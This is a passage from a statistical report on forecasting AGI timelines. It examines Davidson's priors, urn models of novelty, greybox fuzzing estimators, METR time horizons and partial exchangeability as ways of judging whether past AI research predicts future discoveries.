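Davidson does not count each researcher-year as a draw. His draw is a 1% increase in the total number of researcher-years so far. He gets this from a standard economic model in which the level of technology A grows according to

$$\dot A=\delta L A^{\varphi},\qquad \varphi<1,$$

where L is the number of researchers, δ is a constant, and φ describes whether earlier progress makes later progress easier or harder. In this model A is proportional to a fixed power of the total research done, so every 1% of extra research raises A by the same percentage. If each 1% rise in A is equally likely to bring AGI, each 1% of extra research is too.

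As a result, a field whose workforce grows at a steady exponential rate gets the same number of draws every year. The forecast for such a field differs from the calendar-year one only if the field grows unusually quickly or slowly. Davidson takes typical growth to be 4.3% a year, the average for American research since 1930, and AI's growth to be 11%. A year of AI research therefore counts as about 2.5 ordinary years. The 64 past years become 159 failures, and the 16 years to 2036 become 40 further chances. This gives a forecast of 40/(299 + 159 + 40), or 8% (own calculation, which agrees with Davidson's figure). Counting this way nearly doubles the forecast, although it also adds 95 failures to the record.

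If each researcher-year counted as one draw, then with 11% growth the chance of AGI in the coming year would settle at about 10% and stay there, even after a thousand years of failure (own calculation). The chance per draw falls roughly as 1/n after n failed draws, but the number of draws per year grows in proportion to n, so the two effects cancel, as in the doubling example. Davidson rejects this unit partly because he finds it unreasonable to stay so optimistic after so much failure.

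For compute, a draw is a 1% increase in the largest amount used to develop a single system. The table shows the main results, with some allowance for a later start date in the compute row.

| Unit | Low estimate of AGI by 2036 | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| Researcher-years, 1% increase | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| Compute, 1% increase | 2% | 15% | 22% |

Davidson then combined the units, gave some weight to AGI being impossible, and reduced the weight of any rule that would have made AGI likely by 2020. His central estimate is about 8%, with a range from 1% to 18%.

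The unit used to count draws affects how high the estimate can go. With one virtual success and a 1956 start, the estimate cannot exceed m/(n + m), the share of all draws from 1956 to 2036 that still lay ahead in 2020, even with a very optimistic first-trial probability. In calendar years, this limit is 16/80, or 20%. In compute, it depends on future spending. On Davidson's figures, the largest training run grew by nearly 18 factors of ten between 1956 and 2020. It would grow by about 3.3 more by 2036 if the largest run then cost $100 million, and by 6.3 more if it cost $100 billion. The limit is therefore 16% in the first case and 26% in the second (own calculations).

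But as Davidson says, the $100 billion case is plausible only if earlier investment has produced good results. He also notes that the rapid growth in AI researchers is evidence of good progress, which none of his definitions takes into account. So the two more informative of his units both break the rule that the pace of draws must not depend on their results. The forecasts can still be useful, but a jump in spending is evidence about the results of the draws as well as their number.

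### The objection to a constant chance

*Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an explanation of Davidson's report by the research institute Epoch AI, calls a constant chance per draw "somewhat dubious". The problem is clearest with a very early start date. People have arguably tried to automate their work since 5000 BC. If every year since then, including those in the Bronze Age, had the same chance of producing AGI, the thousands of years without it would lower the forecast for 2036 to about 0.2%.

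Davidson responds by counting draws differently. He weights each year by world population, economic growth or technological progress, so that all the years before 1956 amount to between 139 and 220 draws. With γ = 300, the forecast is then about 3%, instead of 4.2% with a 1956 start. But economic growth and technological progress are largely the results of invention, so they can't provide the independent count of attempts at invention that the defence requires.

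He also replies more generally that relaxing the assumption changes little. He tried a model in which researchers must complete several steps in order. In that model, the yearly chance of AGI is close to zero at first, rises for decades, and then slowly declines. When he set both models to give the same chance of AGI within the first 100 years, their yearly chances agreed to within a factor of about two after 50 years. In a similar model, where the steps can come in any order, the central calendar-year forecast rises from 4.2% to 5.4% with two steps and 6.9% with a hundred.

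These results show that Davidson's forecast can be roughly right even if his assumption of exchangeability is wrong. The step models are not exchangeable, because their chance of success climbs for decades, whereas under exchangeability every failure lowers the chance of success on the next draw.

The reason is that the step models leave open how many steps remain, and after 50 years there might be only one. To show the effect of this number, Davidson applies Laplace's rule to independent steps, each attempted without success since 1956. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then 20% if the forecaster knows that one step remains, 4% if two remain, and 0.8% if three remain. He considers his argument inconclusive because he tried only a few kinds of step model.

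His reply works for a forecaster who knows only that AGI has not arrived. A record of 64 failures is the same in any order, so it can't be used to tell whether order matters (own observation). Novelty estimates use a much more detailed record of which kinds have appeared and how often, and a wrong assumption about order can cause far larger errors in them.

Davidson also calculated that five more years without AGI would lower his central estimate for 2036 from 8.0% to 4.6%. Most of the drop comes from having fewer years left, since the average chance per year falls only from about 0.52% to 0.43% (own calculation). But his rules count even impressive progress short of AGI as another failure, so the chance they give to the next draw can only fall.

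Some people who follow AI systems directly now expect much faster progress than they used to. According to the commentary *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, the current pace suggests a median of three years until AGI. This is one person's reading, and it also includes a prediction that progress will slow again in 2026 or 2027, as reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a sizable share of spending on compute.

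### What METR's time horizon measures

The commentary relies on measurements by METR, an organisation that tests how well AI systems carry out tasks on their own. METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, runs the AI system on the tasks, and fits a curve that relates its success rate to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate. It measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the AI system takes to do them.

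METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) updated these estimates in January with a larger set of tasks. The table shows how many days the horizon took to double.

| Models released | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The acceleration appears with both sets of tasks, but its size depends on the set. The new tasks lowered the scores of two early versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, and raised the score of GPT-5 by 55%, which makes the line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. It also had no new measurements for models from before 2023, so the first row joins old estimates to new ones.

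The long tasks are the weakest part of METR's measurements, because METR had timed human experts on only 5 of the 31 tasks that would take a person eight hours or more and estimated the rest. The horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in the January table, was 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729.

Newer measurements have not settled the rate. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), even the larger set was nearly saturated, as the best models could already do most of the tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which it updates with new results, records a March correction to an error in the statistical fit, so the January figures warrant some caution. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

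METR plots the horizon against calendar time, so even if we measured an acceleration perfectly, we could not tell from it whether exchangeability had failed. A fall in the doubling time from 196 to 89 days is a 2.2-fold speed-up. If laboratories also made 2.2 times as many draws per day, progress per draw would be unchanged (own calculation). To distinguish more draws per day from more progress per draw, a forecaster needs a count of draws for the same period, and AI systems that help with research would make that count even harder to define.

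### Better scores and new kinds

The scores show that model releases are not exchangeable in one respect. If they were, and there were no ties, the nth release would have a 1/n chance of setting a record, because each of the first n would be equally likely to have the top score. The January update lists old-task horizons for twelve models, from the first version of GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5. Taken in order of release, nine of them set a record for the list. Under exchangeability, we would expect about three records, and the chance of nine or more would be about 1 in 14,000 (own calculations).

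METR tends to test notable models, which inflates the number of records, and some of the steps between records are smaller than the margins of error. But selection would have to be extreme to explain nine records, because an exchangeable series would need about 4,500 releases before we could expect that many (own calculation). The rise from 5 minutes to nearly 5 hours is also far too large to be noise.

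This rules out exchangeability for the scores, but a novelty estimate depends on which draws are of the same kind, and a score can rise a lot without anything new appearing. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, which introduced the time horizon, attributes the gains mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use.

GPT-5's results illustrate how greater reliability alone can raise a score. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Suppose it succeeded half the time on the mixed third and its successor always succeeds on those tasks. The average success rate would rise from 50% to 67%, even though the successor would complete only tasks that GPT-5 had already completed at least once (own calculation).

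A forecaster could divide the horizon into bands and count each band as a kind, but how fast new kinds appear would then depend on the bands. If every doubling counts as a new kind, a horizon that doubles every 196 days produces about 1.9 new kinds every year. If every additional hour counts as a new kind, the same horizon produces more than three times as many each year as the year before (own calculations). The data don't determine which bands to use, and steady exponential growth looks like accelerating novelty only when the bands are an hour wide.

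The time horizon can also miss new kinds of development. METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they need clear goals that a computer can check. An AI system could therefore design a new type of drug without changing its time horizon.

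## What happens when discoveries make further discoveries more likely?

Hiring more researchers only makes draws more frequent, but a discovery can change what later draws are likely to show. The Transformer, for example, made BERT possible, and BERT gave researchers something new to modify and study. Exchangeability can still hold when the past influences the future in this way, as De Morgan's urn has already shown. An urn that the mathematician George Pólya described in 1930 makes the reason easier to see.

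### Pólya's urn

An urn holds one red ball and one blue ball. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. A colour that gets an early lead tends to keep it.

The order of the colours still carries no information. Red, red, blue has probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, and red, blue, red has probability 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 = 1/12 (own calculation). The urn grows by one ball per draw whichever colour is drawn, so the denominators are 2, 3 and 4 in every order. The numerators are also the same, but in a different sequence.

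After N draws of which r were red, the next ball is red with probability (r + 1)/(N + 2). This is Laplace's rule, which we described earlier as the rule of someone learning about a fixed but unknown frequency. So a long run of red has two possible explanations. Each red draw may have made red more likely, or red may have been common from the start and the observer gradually found out. Both explanations give the same probability to every sequence of colours, so we cannot tell them apart from a record of colours, however long it is (own observation).

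The same ambiguity affects the popularity of a research method. Its share of papers may grow because researchers copy one another, or because it was always the better method and the evidence took time to arrive. If the papers are exchangeable, we can't tell which explanation is right from a list of which papers used the method.

### An urn that gains new colours

Pólya's urn yields only colours that were in it at the start. De Morgan's urn can produce new colours, but drawing one does not make another more likely. *The dynamics of correlated novelties* (Tria, Loreto and colleagues, 2013) proposed an urn in which it does. The idea came from the biologist Stuart Kauffman, who called everything one step away from what already exists the "adjacent possible". Each new thing brings further things within reach. The paper's example is video sharing, which was not possible when internet connections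 ran at 14.4 kilobits per second.

Their urn starts with M balls, all of different colours. Each draw has up to three steps:

1. Draw a ball at random, write down its colour and put it back.
2. Add ρ more balls of that colour.
3. If the colour has never been drawn before, also add ν + 1 balls, each of a colour that the urn has never held.

The number ρ sets how strongly use of a kind encourages more use of it, and ν sets how strongly a discovery triggers others. The urn represents what is possible, while the written record includes only what has happened, so a colour counts as new when someone first draws it, even if a ball of that colour has been in the urn for a long time.

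The novelty probability follows from counting balls. Suppose that N draws have produced k kinds. Each discovery turns one unseen colour into a seen one and adds ν + 1 unseen colours, a net gain of ν, so M + νk balls have unseen colours. The urn has also gained ρ balls with every draw and ν + 1 more with every discovery. Hence the novelty probability is

$$\frac{M+\nu k}{M+\rho N+(\nu+1)k}.$$

If ν is smaller than ρ, the number of kinds grows roughly in proportion to N raised to the power ν/ρ, so discoveries become rarer. If ν is larger than ρ, the share of draws that produce new kinds approaches (ν − ρ)/(ν + 1). With ν = 3 and ρ = 1, that share is one half.

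### The balance that restores exchangeability

This urn is not exchangeable. Suppose ρ = 2, ν = 1 and M = 2, with the kinds again labelled in order of appearance. The pattern A, A, B has probability 1/2 × 3/8, or 18.75%, while A, B, A has probability 1/2 × 3/10, or 15% (own calculation). The probabilities differ because a repeat adds two balls to the urn and a discovery adds four. The urn holds 8 balls after A, A but 10 after A, B, so any particular ball is less likely to be drawn next after A, B. In A, A, B, the discovery of B comes last, so the balls it adds don't affect the pattern's probability.

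Tria, Loreto and Servedio (2018), in *Zipf's, Heaps' and Taylor's laws are determined by the expansion*, describe a small change that removes the problem. When the colour is new, add only ρ − (ν + 1) copies of it instead of ρ. Together with the ν + 1 unseen colours, a discovery then adds exactly ρ balls, the same as a repeat. After N draws the urn holds M + ρN balls regardless of what was drawn, and the novelty probability becomes

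$$\frac{M+\nu k}{M+\rho N}=\frac{\theta+\alpha k}{N+\theta},\qquad \alpha=\frac{\nu}{\rho},\quad \theta=\frac{M}{\rho}.$$

This is the two-parameter rule, and the probabilities of known kinds follow it too. A colour drawn n_j times has ρn_j − ν balls in the urn, so its probability is (n_j − α)/(N + θ). In the small example, the sequence A, A, B now has probability 1/4 × 1/2 and A, B, A has 3/4 × 1/6, both equal to 1/8 (own calculation).

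In the balanced urn, a discovery still makes the next discovery more likely than a repeat would. In the example, the third ball has a 4/6 chance of being new if the first two were both discoveries, and a 3/6 chance if the second was a repeat. The draws are exchangeable anyway, because triggering breaks exchangeability only when its effect differs from the exact amount that the balance requires.

There is no obvious reason why AI research should satisfy that balance. It would mean that the more new directions a method opens, the less its first use encourages people to use it again, with the two effects cancelling exactly. The Transformer seems to have opened many directions and attracted many users at the same time. The balance also requires ρ to be at least ν + 1, which rules out the steady rate of discovery that strong triggering produces.

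Tria and colleagues conclude in the 2018 paper that exploring a fixed space of possibilities, however large, cannot explain the growth patterns found in real data. They base this on an urn that starts with a huge number of equally likely colours and never gains more. The number of kinds drawn from that urn rises with every draw at first and then levels off, whereas real records keep growing along a power law. But the conclusion is too strong, because by Kingman's theorem the balanced urn gives every pattern the same probability as darts thrown at a strip whose bands never change. A fixed space with very unequal bands can therefore produce the same power law, so the power law alone is not evidence that the possibilities expand (own argument).

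When triggering outweighs reinforcement, no such strip exists. The 2013 paper shows that the count of each colour then grows in proportion to N raised to the power ρ/ν. With ν = 3 and ρ = 1, when the record becomes 1,000 times longer, the count of an early colour becomes 10 times larger, so its share falls to a hundredth of what it was (own calculation). The colour keeps recurring while its share shrinks to zero, which cannot happen in an exchangeable sequence.

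Even in this urn, draws do not become more likely to produce something new. The urn starts with only unseen colours, so the probability of novelty begins at 1. In the smooth approximation that Tria and colleagues use, that probability then falls towards (ν − ρ)/(ν + 1) without ever rising (own derivation). Anyone who thinks AI experiments are becoming more likely to find something new must therefore assume a stronger kind of feedback.

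### Words, songs and hashtags

Researchers have mostly tested these urns on records of everyday online activity. In the 2013 study, the number of distinct items grew as a power of the number of draws, with an exponent of 0.45 for words in books, 0.77 for Wikipedia edits and 0.78 for tags on bookmarks. The balanced and unbalanced urns predict the same exponent when it is below 1, as all of these are, so these exponents don't show which urn fits better.

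*Universalities in the Avalanche Dynamics of Novelties and Non-Novelties* (Santoro, Petri and Tria, 2025) examines the gaps between one new item and the next. It fits the balanced urn to the growth in the number of kinds and checks whether the fitted urn also predicts the lengths of the gaps. The values of α in the table are this report's own calculations from the paper's fitted parameters.

| Record | α | Long gaps, compared with the balanced urn |
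|---|---|---|
| GitHub users | 0.57 | As predicted |
| GitHub software projects | 0.76 | As predicted |
| Twitter users | 0.55 | As predicted |
| Twitter hashtags | 0.86 | As predicted |
| Last.fm songs | 0.68 | Slightly more common |
| Wikipedia text | 0.62 | Much more common |
| Gutenberg books | 0.47 | Much more common |

The two text collections don't match the urn because they join many separate texts. A single Wikipedia page matches it well. When Santoro and colleagues simulated each page or book with its own fitted urn and joined the results end to end, they reproduced the long gaps, but this didn't explain the pattern of short gaps in the books.

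The good fits in the upper rows are weaker evidence for exchangeability than they look. Santoro and colleagues report that the general urn, which is not exchangeable, gives the same results. Gap lengths depend on how quickly novelty declines, and both urns can match that rate.

Shuffling the record is a better test, because an exchangeable record should look much the same afterwards. The 2013 study grouped Last.fm songs by writer and Wikipedia pages by the page that first linked to them. Items from the same group appeared closer together in the real records than in shuffled copies, as we would expect if hearing one song leads people to others by the same writer. The simple urn doesn't produce this clustering, so the study added a version in which drawing a colour temporarily makes related colours more likely.

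In *Taylor's law in innovation processes*, Tria, Crimaldi and colleagues (2020) cut a stream of Twitter hashtags into 346 stretches of 100,000 hashtags each. They kept a running count of the distinct hashtags in each stretch and compared the average count with its spread across stretches. The spread grew in proportion to the average, both in the original order and when they shuffled the hashtags within each stretch. But when they shuffled across all the stretches, the spread eventually grew only with the square root of the average. Bookmark tags gave the same results, while for words and songs even shuffling within stretches made a difference.

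If the whole stream of hashtags were exchangeable, the second shuffle should not have mattered either. Hashtags therefore appear exchangeable over a short stretch but not over a long one (own inference). A forecaster who checks a single year of AI papers and finds no sign that order matters could wrongly assume the same of a longer period.

These records also differ from AI research. A new song in the Last.fm data is new only to the listeners in the sample, and they didn't have to invent it by building on songs they had already heard. Santoro and colleagues treat personal novelties and real innovations together because they follow similar statistical patterns, but we have just seen that quite different processes can produce those patterns.

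### Testers that learn from their finds

Software testing is a closer parallel, in which researchers can measure how much feedback damages novelty estimates. A fuzzer is a program that feeds many generated inputs to other software to try to make it fail. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, proposed treating fuzzing as a search for species, with each input as a draw and each path through the software's code as a species. A tester can then use the novelty probability to decide whether to continue. If no input has exposed a bug so far, this probability is also an upper limit on the chance that the next one will, because a first bug would be new.

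A *blackbox* fuzzer draws all its inputs from one fixed distribution, so the draws are exchangeable. A *greybox* fuzzer keeps any input that reached new code and makes further inputs by altering the ones it kept. Suppose a program checks a four-byte password one byte at a time, and each correct byte opens new code. A random guess has about a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of matching the password. If a greybox fuzzer has saved an input with three correct bytes and changes one byte at random, it has a 1 in 1,024 chance (own calculation). A single change could not have succeeded when the fuzzer had no correct bytes.

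In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) use the term adaptive bias for this problem, in which the chance of discovering a specific error rises over time. They found that estimators designed for blackbox fuzzing substantially understate the true risk in a greybox campaign. If an engineer stops when the estimated risk falls below an acceptable level, the campaign may need to run orders of magnitude longer before the true risk reaches that level.

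We can see why by taking the Good–Turing estimate apart. On average, it equals

$$\frac{E[n_1]}{N}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}P(\text{draw } i \text{ has no match in the record}).$$

Under exchangeability, every term in the average equals the last one, which is the chance that the final draw was new. This is why the shuffled slips gave the right answer. In a greybox campaign, later draws reach places that earlier ones could not, so they are more likely to have no match. The average is then lower than the last term, which is the one the tester cares about (own derivation).

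The estimate can also be too high. If 50 draws each show a different kind and the next 50 all show one further kind, the Good–Turing estimate is 50%, even though the last 49 draws showed nothing new (own example). A research field that tries many approaches once and then settles on a single one would leave a record like this. So a forecaster who knows only that exchangeability fails can't tell whether her estimate is too high or too low.

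Böhme's earlier results were more encouraging. He ran a greybox fuzzer on six programs for a combined 8.2 months and found that the estimates became more accurate as inputs accumulated, despite the feedback. This may be because feedback matters less late in a campaign, once most of the reachable code has been found. In February 2026, Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues published a plan to test this explanation by running greybox and blackbox fuzzers from the same starting inputs (*Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*). They consider it unclear whether the bias steadily shrinks, levels off or grows again.

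Their measure of adaptive bias is the number of new pieces of code that the greybox fuzzer finds with its next input, minus the number that the blackbox fuzzer finds with its own. If both fuzzers eventually reach the same code, these differences must add up to zero, so negative values must follow an early lead for the greybox fuzzer (own derivation). The measure can fall simply because the greybox fuzzer has less left to find, which alone would not make its estimates correct.

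### Shuffling one stretch at a time

In *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, Liyanage, Lee and colleagues (2024) tried to correct for the feedback when forecasting the coverage rate, the number of new pieces of code found per unit of testing. They started from the idea that the fuzzer's behaviour changes much less over part of a campaign than over all of it.

For each moment in the campaign, they shuffle the stretch of the record leading up to it. Shuffling keeps the number of times each piece of code appeared but removes the order, as if a blackbox fuzzer with the same average behaviour had produced the record. They then apply a standard estimator to the shuffled record. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the estimates for successive moments fall roughly on a straight line, which they extend into the future.

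Choosing a stretch involves a compromise, because a longer one gives the estimator more data but also contains more change. The stretches are also fairly long. At the setting in one illustration, the stretch that ends at the 10,000th unit of testing begins at about the 631st (own calculation), so it leaves out only the first 6% of the record. Much of the correction must therefore come from following how the estimates change over time.

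The new method was compared with an extrapolation formula from ecology in week-long campaigns on five programs. On four of them, its error was at least ten times smaller. Its advantage was clearest in long-range forecasts, up to three times the length of the campaign so far. On a more practical task, predicting when the coverage rate would fall to a chosen target, the new method was significantly more accurate on three of the five programs, coming 35% to 77% closer.

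This is good evidence that a forecaster can work with a record that is not exchangeable if the change is gradual and regular. But the straight line was observed in fuzzing, and no theorem guarantees that it will continue. Nobody has shown that the rate of new kinds in AI research follows such a line, and a forecaster has only one history to check it on, whereas Liyanage and colleagues could run many campaigns.

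### Discoveries that arrive in clusters

A later study, *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025), seems to contradict the finding that Good–Turing estimates are too low. It found that these estimates substantially overstate the chance of reaching new code, even when the inputs come from a fixed distribution. The study counts each piece of code as a kind, and a single run of the software can pass through hundreds of them.

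An imaginary program illustrates the problem. Most inputs run 20 to 30 pieces of its code, but a rare input runs about 1,000. The first such input comes on the 100th run.

| Runs so far | Pieces of code seen once | Good–Turing estimate | Runs containing such a piece | Estimate from runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 4 | 0.04 | 2 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 1,021 | 10.21 | 3 | 0.03 |
| 190 | 1,533 | 8.07 | 3 | 0.02 |

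Dividing the number of pieces seen once by the number of runs can give a figure such as 10.21, which can't be a probability. It estimates how many new pieces the next run will reveal on average, and that average can be large even if most runs reveal none. Lee and Böhme therefore count the runs that contain at least one piece seen only once, a method developed by the statisticians Ma and Chao. On eight real programs, this method's median error was a fifth of the Good–Turing estimate's.

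The two findings are compatible because they concern different mistakes. In greybox fuzzing, the runs are not exchangeable because later ones are better at finding new code, and this makes the estimate too low. In Lee and Böhme's example, the runs are exchangeable, but the estimate is too high because it treats a thousand pieces found together as a thousand separate pieces of evidence. Both mistakes can occur in the same campaign and partly cancel, so an estimate may look accurate despite containing both (own inference).

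The second mistake is also easy to make with records of AI research. Suppose that four of 100 papers each introduce one technique that no other paper uses, and that a fifth introduces a system with 20 such techniques. Dividing the 24 techniques by the 100 papers gives 24%, but only 5% of the papers contain a technique found in no other paper (own example). If each draw is a paper, the correct figure is 5%.

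### AI systems that help to build AI systems

Laboratories now use AI systems to develop new ones, much as a greybox fuzzer builds on the inputs it has saved. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, it said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, with people still supervising.

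Both figures are self-reported, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings for the second. The figures measure who does the work, not how much gets done. An 80% share for Claude means about five times as much code in total if Anthropic's staff write as much as before, but no change in the total if Claude has only taken over work that people used to do (own calculation). Anthropic found no sustained twofold acceleration.

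In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues likewise judged that the feedback loops were not yet self-sustaining. If each discovery leads directly to an average of r further discoveries, and r is below 1, a single discovery starts a chain that averages 1/(1 − r) discoveries, including the first. That average is 2 if r is 0.5 and 10 if r is 0.9, and it is infinite if r is 1 (own calculation). A loop that is not self-sustaining can therefore still account for most discoveries.

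How AI systems affect a novelty estimate depends on how they help researchers. If Claude only lets researchers run the same experiments sooner, it adds draws per month, as hiring more researchers does. If it suggests experiments that nobody would otherwise have tried, each draw may become more likely to show a new kind, and estimates based on the older record would then be too low. It could also make minor variations on known methods so easy to produce that they fill much of the record, making each draw less likely to show a new kind. Anthropic's percentages are compatible with all three possibilities.

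## Do the weaker symmetries of de Finetti, Diaconis and Freedman fit AI development?

Exchangeability fails on the record of recurrent networks because it makes a paper from 2016 interchangeable with one from 2022. A forecaster could instead assume only that the order of papers within each year carries no information, and allow any differences between years. De Finetti described this weaker condition in 1938. The mathematicians Persi Diaconis and David Freedman studied another in 1980, in which the information lies in how often one kind of draw follows another. Both conditions allow histories that full exchangeability forbids, but a forecaster also needs them to be strong enough to support an estimate.

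### Shuffling within groups

Under de Finetti's condition, *partial exchangeability*, the draws fall into groups, and reordering the draws within a group doesn't change the probability of the record. Diaconis (2022), in *Partial Exchangeability for Contingency Tables*, gives the example of men and women who each have one of two outcomes. Suppose someone judges each group exchangeable whatever the other group's outcomes are. If both sequences could continue indefinitely, she must reason as if each group had its own fixed frequency, with one joint prior over the two frequencies.

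Di Cecco (2009), in *On the extendibility of partially and Markov exchangeable binary sequences*, states the result for any number of groups. If group i has n_i draws, of which k_i are successes, a particular record has probability

$$\int \prod_{i=1}^{g}\theta_i^{\,k_i}(1-\theta_i)^{\,n_i-k_i}\,d\nu(\theta_1,\dots,\theta_g).$$

Here θ_i is the unknown frequency of success in group i, and ν is the joint prior over all the frequencies. Data on one group bear on another only through ν. Most useful priors lie between two extremes. If ν allows only equal frequencies, the draws are fully exchangeable and the groups don't matter. If ν makes the frequencies independent, we learn nothing about the women from data on the men.

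If we assume only that AI papers from the same year are exchangeable, the share of recurrent networks can fall from 43% to 7% across years without contradicting the assumption. The Twitter hashtags seem to behave like this, since they looked exchangeable over short stretches but not over long ones.

Grouping can also improve a novelty estimate. Within a group, every draw has the same chance of having no match anywhere in the record, so the argument with the shuffled slips still works there. We count the kinds whose only appearance in the whole record is in the latest group, and divide by the number of draws in that group (own derivation). Suppose the invented record of 100 draws, with 8 kinds seen once, has 50 early draws and 50 late ones. If 7 of the 8 kinds fall in the late half, the estimate for another late draw is 7/50, or 14%, instead of the pooled 8%. If only 1 does, it is 2%. This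 estimate is noisier than the pooled one, with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points in the first case (own calculations).

Shorter periods make the assumption easier to believe but also weaken it. In the extreme case, every draw is its own group, so no group has two draws to swap. Leonetti (2016) points out in *Finite Partially Exchangeable Laws Are Signed Mixtures of Product Laws* that every probability distribution then satisfies the condition.

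### A group with no draws yet

The improved estimate applies to another draw from the latest group. But a forecaster usually wants to know about next year, and next year's group has no observations yet.

For an empty group, n_i and k_i are both zero, so its frequency drops out of the product in the formula. Data from other groups can still change her forecast, but only through ν. Suppose she has seen so many papers from an old period that she knows 40% of them used a certain method. The table gives her forecast for the next period under three priors (own example).

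| Belief about the new period | Forecast share |
|---|---|
| The share will be the same as before | 40% |
| The share will be half what it was | 20% |
| The share has nothing to do with the old one, and all values are equally likely | 50% |

If all three priors treat every share in the old period as equally likely, each possible record from that period has the same probability under all three, so no amount of old data can favour one over the others.

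Data from several past periods would help, because the forecaster could see how far the share moved each time. But to apply those movements to the next period, she has to assume that it will resemble the past ones. This is another assumption of exchangeability, about periods instead of papers, and she has far fewer periods than papers.

Grouping by method has a different weakness. The condition assumes that we know which group each item belongs to, as with the men and women. It can support an estimate of what another Transformer paper will contain, but not of the chance that the next important paper will use a method nobody has invented yet. That method's group has no draws, and the forecaster may not have thought to include it in ν.

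Papers on one method may not be exchangeable either. Early papers on the Transformer had to show that it worked, while later ones, such as the paper that introduced BERT, could start from that result. A forecaster could divide the papers on each method by period, but she would then have both problems at once.

### Periods that are almost alike

A forecaster who expects next year to resemble this year, though not exactly, can express this through ν. *Approximate exchangeability and de Finetti priors in 2022* (Diaconis, 2023) reviews de Finetti's approach to such *approximate exchangeability* and his suggestions for choosing informative priors. With two groups, we can picture the prior as weight spread over a square, with one group's frequency on each axis. Full exchangeability puts all the weight on the diagonal, where the frequencies are equal, while approximate exchangeability puts it near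 the diagonal.

How near determines how much old data are worth. Suppose that a method's share in the old period was x, and that the forecaster expects the new share to be close to x, give or take a standard deviation of s. In the usual bell-curve approximation, an unlimited supply of old papers then counts for as much as

$$\frac{x(1-x)}{s^2}$$

papers from the new period (own derivation). The peak share of recurrent networks was 43%. If the forecaster allows for a shift of 5 percentage points, all the papers of 2016 together are worth about 98 new ones. If she allows for a shift of 36 points, which is what happened by 2022, they are worth about two (own calculations).

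I think this is a fair way to use old records over a year or two. Unlike full exchangeability, it lets a modest amount of new evidence outweigh a large amount of old evidence. But the answer depends almost entirely on s, and the old period alone contains no information about s. A prior that is symmetric about the diagonal also treats a rise and a fall as equally likely, which poorly describes a method that others are replacing.

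### Records that end

De Finetti's theorem for groups, like his original one, requires sequences that could go on forever. This requirement fits AI research poorly, since a period such as 2013–2016 has ended and its sequence can't continue.

If only finitely many draws are exchangeable, the theorem holds approximately. Diaconis and Freedman bounded the error in *Finite Exchangeable Sequences*, another paper of 1980, and a simple bound takes only a few lines. Suppose that n draws are exchangeable and we look at the first k. Once we know what the n draws were but not their order, those k are a random sample from them without replacement. If we sampled with replacement instead, the draws would be independent with fixed frequencies, and averaging over the possible contents of the n draws would give one of de Finetti's mixtures. The two procedures agree unless sampling with replacement picks the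 same draw twice. The chance of that is at most

$$\frac{k(k-1)}{2n}$$

(own derivation). This limits the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event.

The bag with one white and one black ball is the worst case. With k = n = 2, the bound is 1/2, and the true distance is also 1/2, because two independent draws with an unknown frequency match in color at least half the time, while the two balls in the bag never match.

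To bring the bound down to one percentage point, the forecaster needs 4,500 exchangeable draws for a record of 10 draws and 495,000 for a record of 100. Ustyuzhanin and colleagues' collection of sequence-modelling papers averages about 2,400 papers a year. If only papers from the same year are exchangeable, the bound is about 2 percentage points for 10 papers, but for 100 papers it exceeds 100% and is therefore useless (own calculations). The actual error may be much smaller, since the bound allows for the worst possible arrangement of kinds.

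Leonetti's theorem is exact for finite groups, but its "prior" may contain negative weights. For the bag, weights of 2 on a fair coin, −1/2 on a coin that always lands heads and −1/2 on one that always lands tails add up to 1. Two matching draws then have probability 2 × 1/4 − 1/2 = 0 for each colour, and the two mixed orders correctly get 1/2 each (own calculation). Nobody can hold a belief with weight −1/2, so the formula gives the right probabilities but can't be interpreted as learning about a fixed frequency.

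The difference matters for discovery. Leonetti shows that with an ordinary, non-negative prior, one success never makes the next success in the same group less likely. But if the stock of easy discoveries is finite, each one leaves fewer to find and so makes the next less likely. The same is true of Bostrom's urn, even if it is perfectly mixed, because nobody puts the balls back.

Even if each group of draws could be the start of an endless exchangeable sequence, the groups together might not be. Di Cecco gives an example with two groups of two draws each, where extending both together would require their long-run frequencies to have a correlation of about 1.24 (own calculation from his figures), which is impossible because a correlation cannot exceed 1. A forecaster who models each period separately and then assumes a strong link between them can end up with a similarly impossible model.

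For novelty estimates, however, a short record is a minor problem, because the argument with the slips needs only N + 1 exchangeable draws, not an infinite sequence. A change of direction in the record is a much more serious problem.

### Letting the last draw define the group

De Finetti also suggested grouping each draw by the one before it. The order of the draws then matters, but only from one draw to the next.

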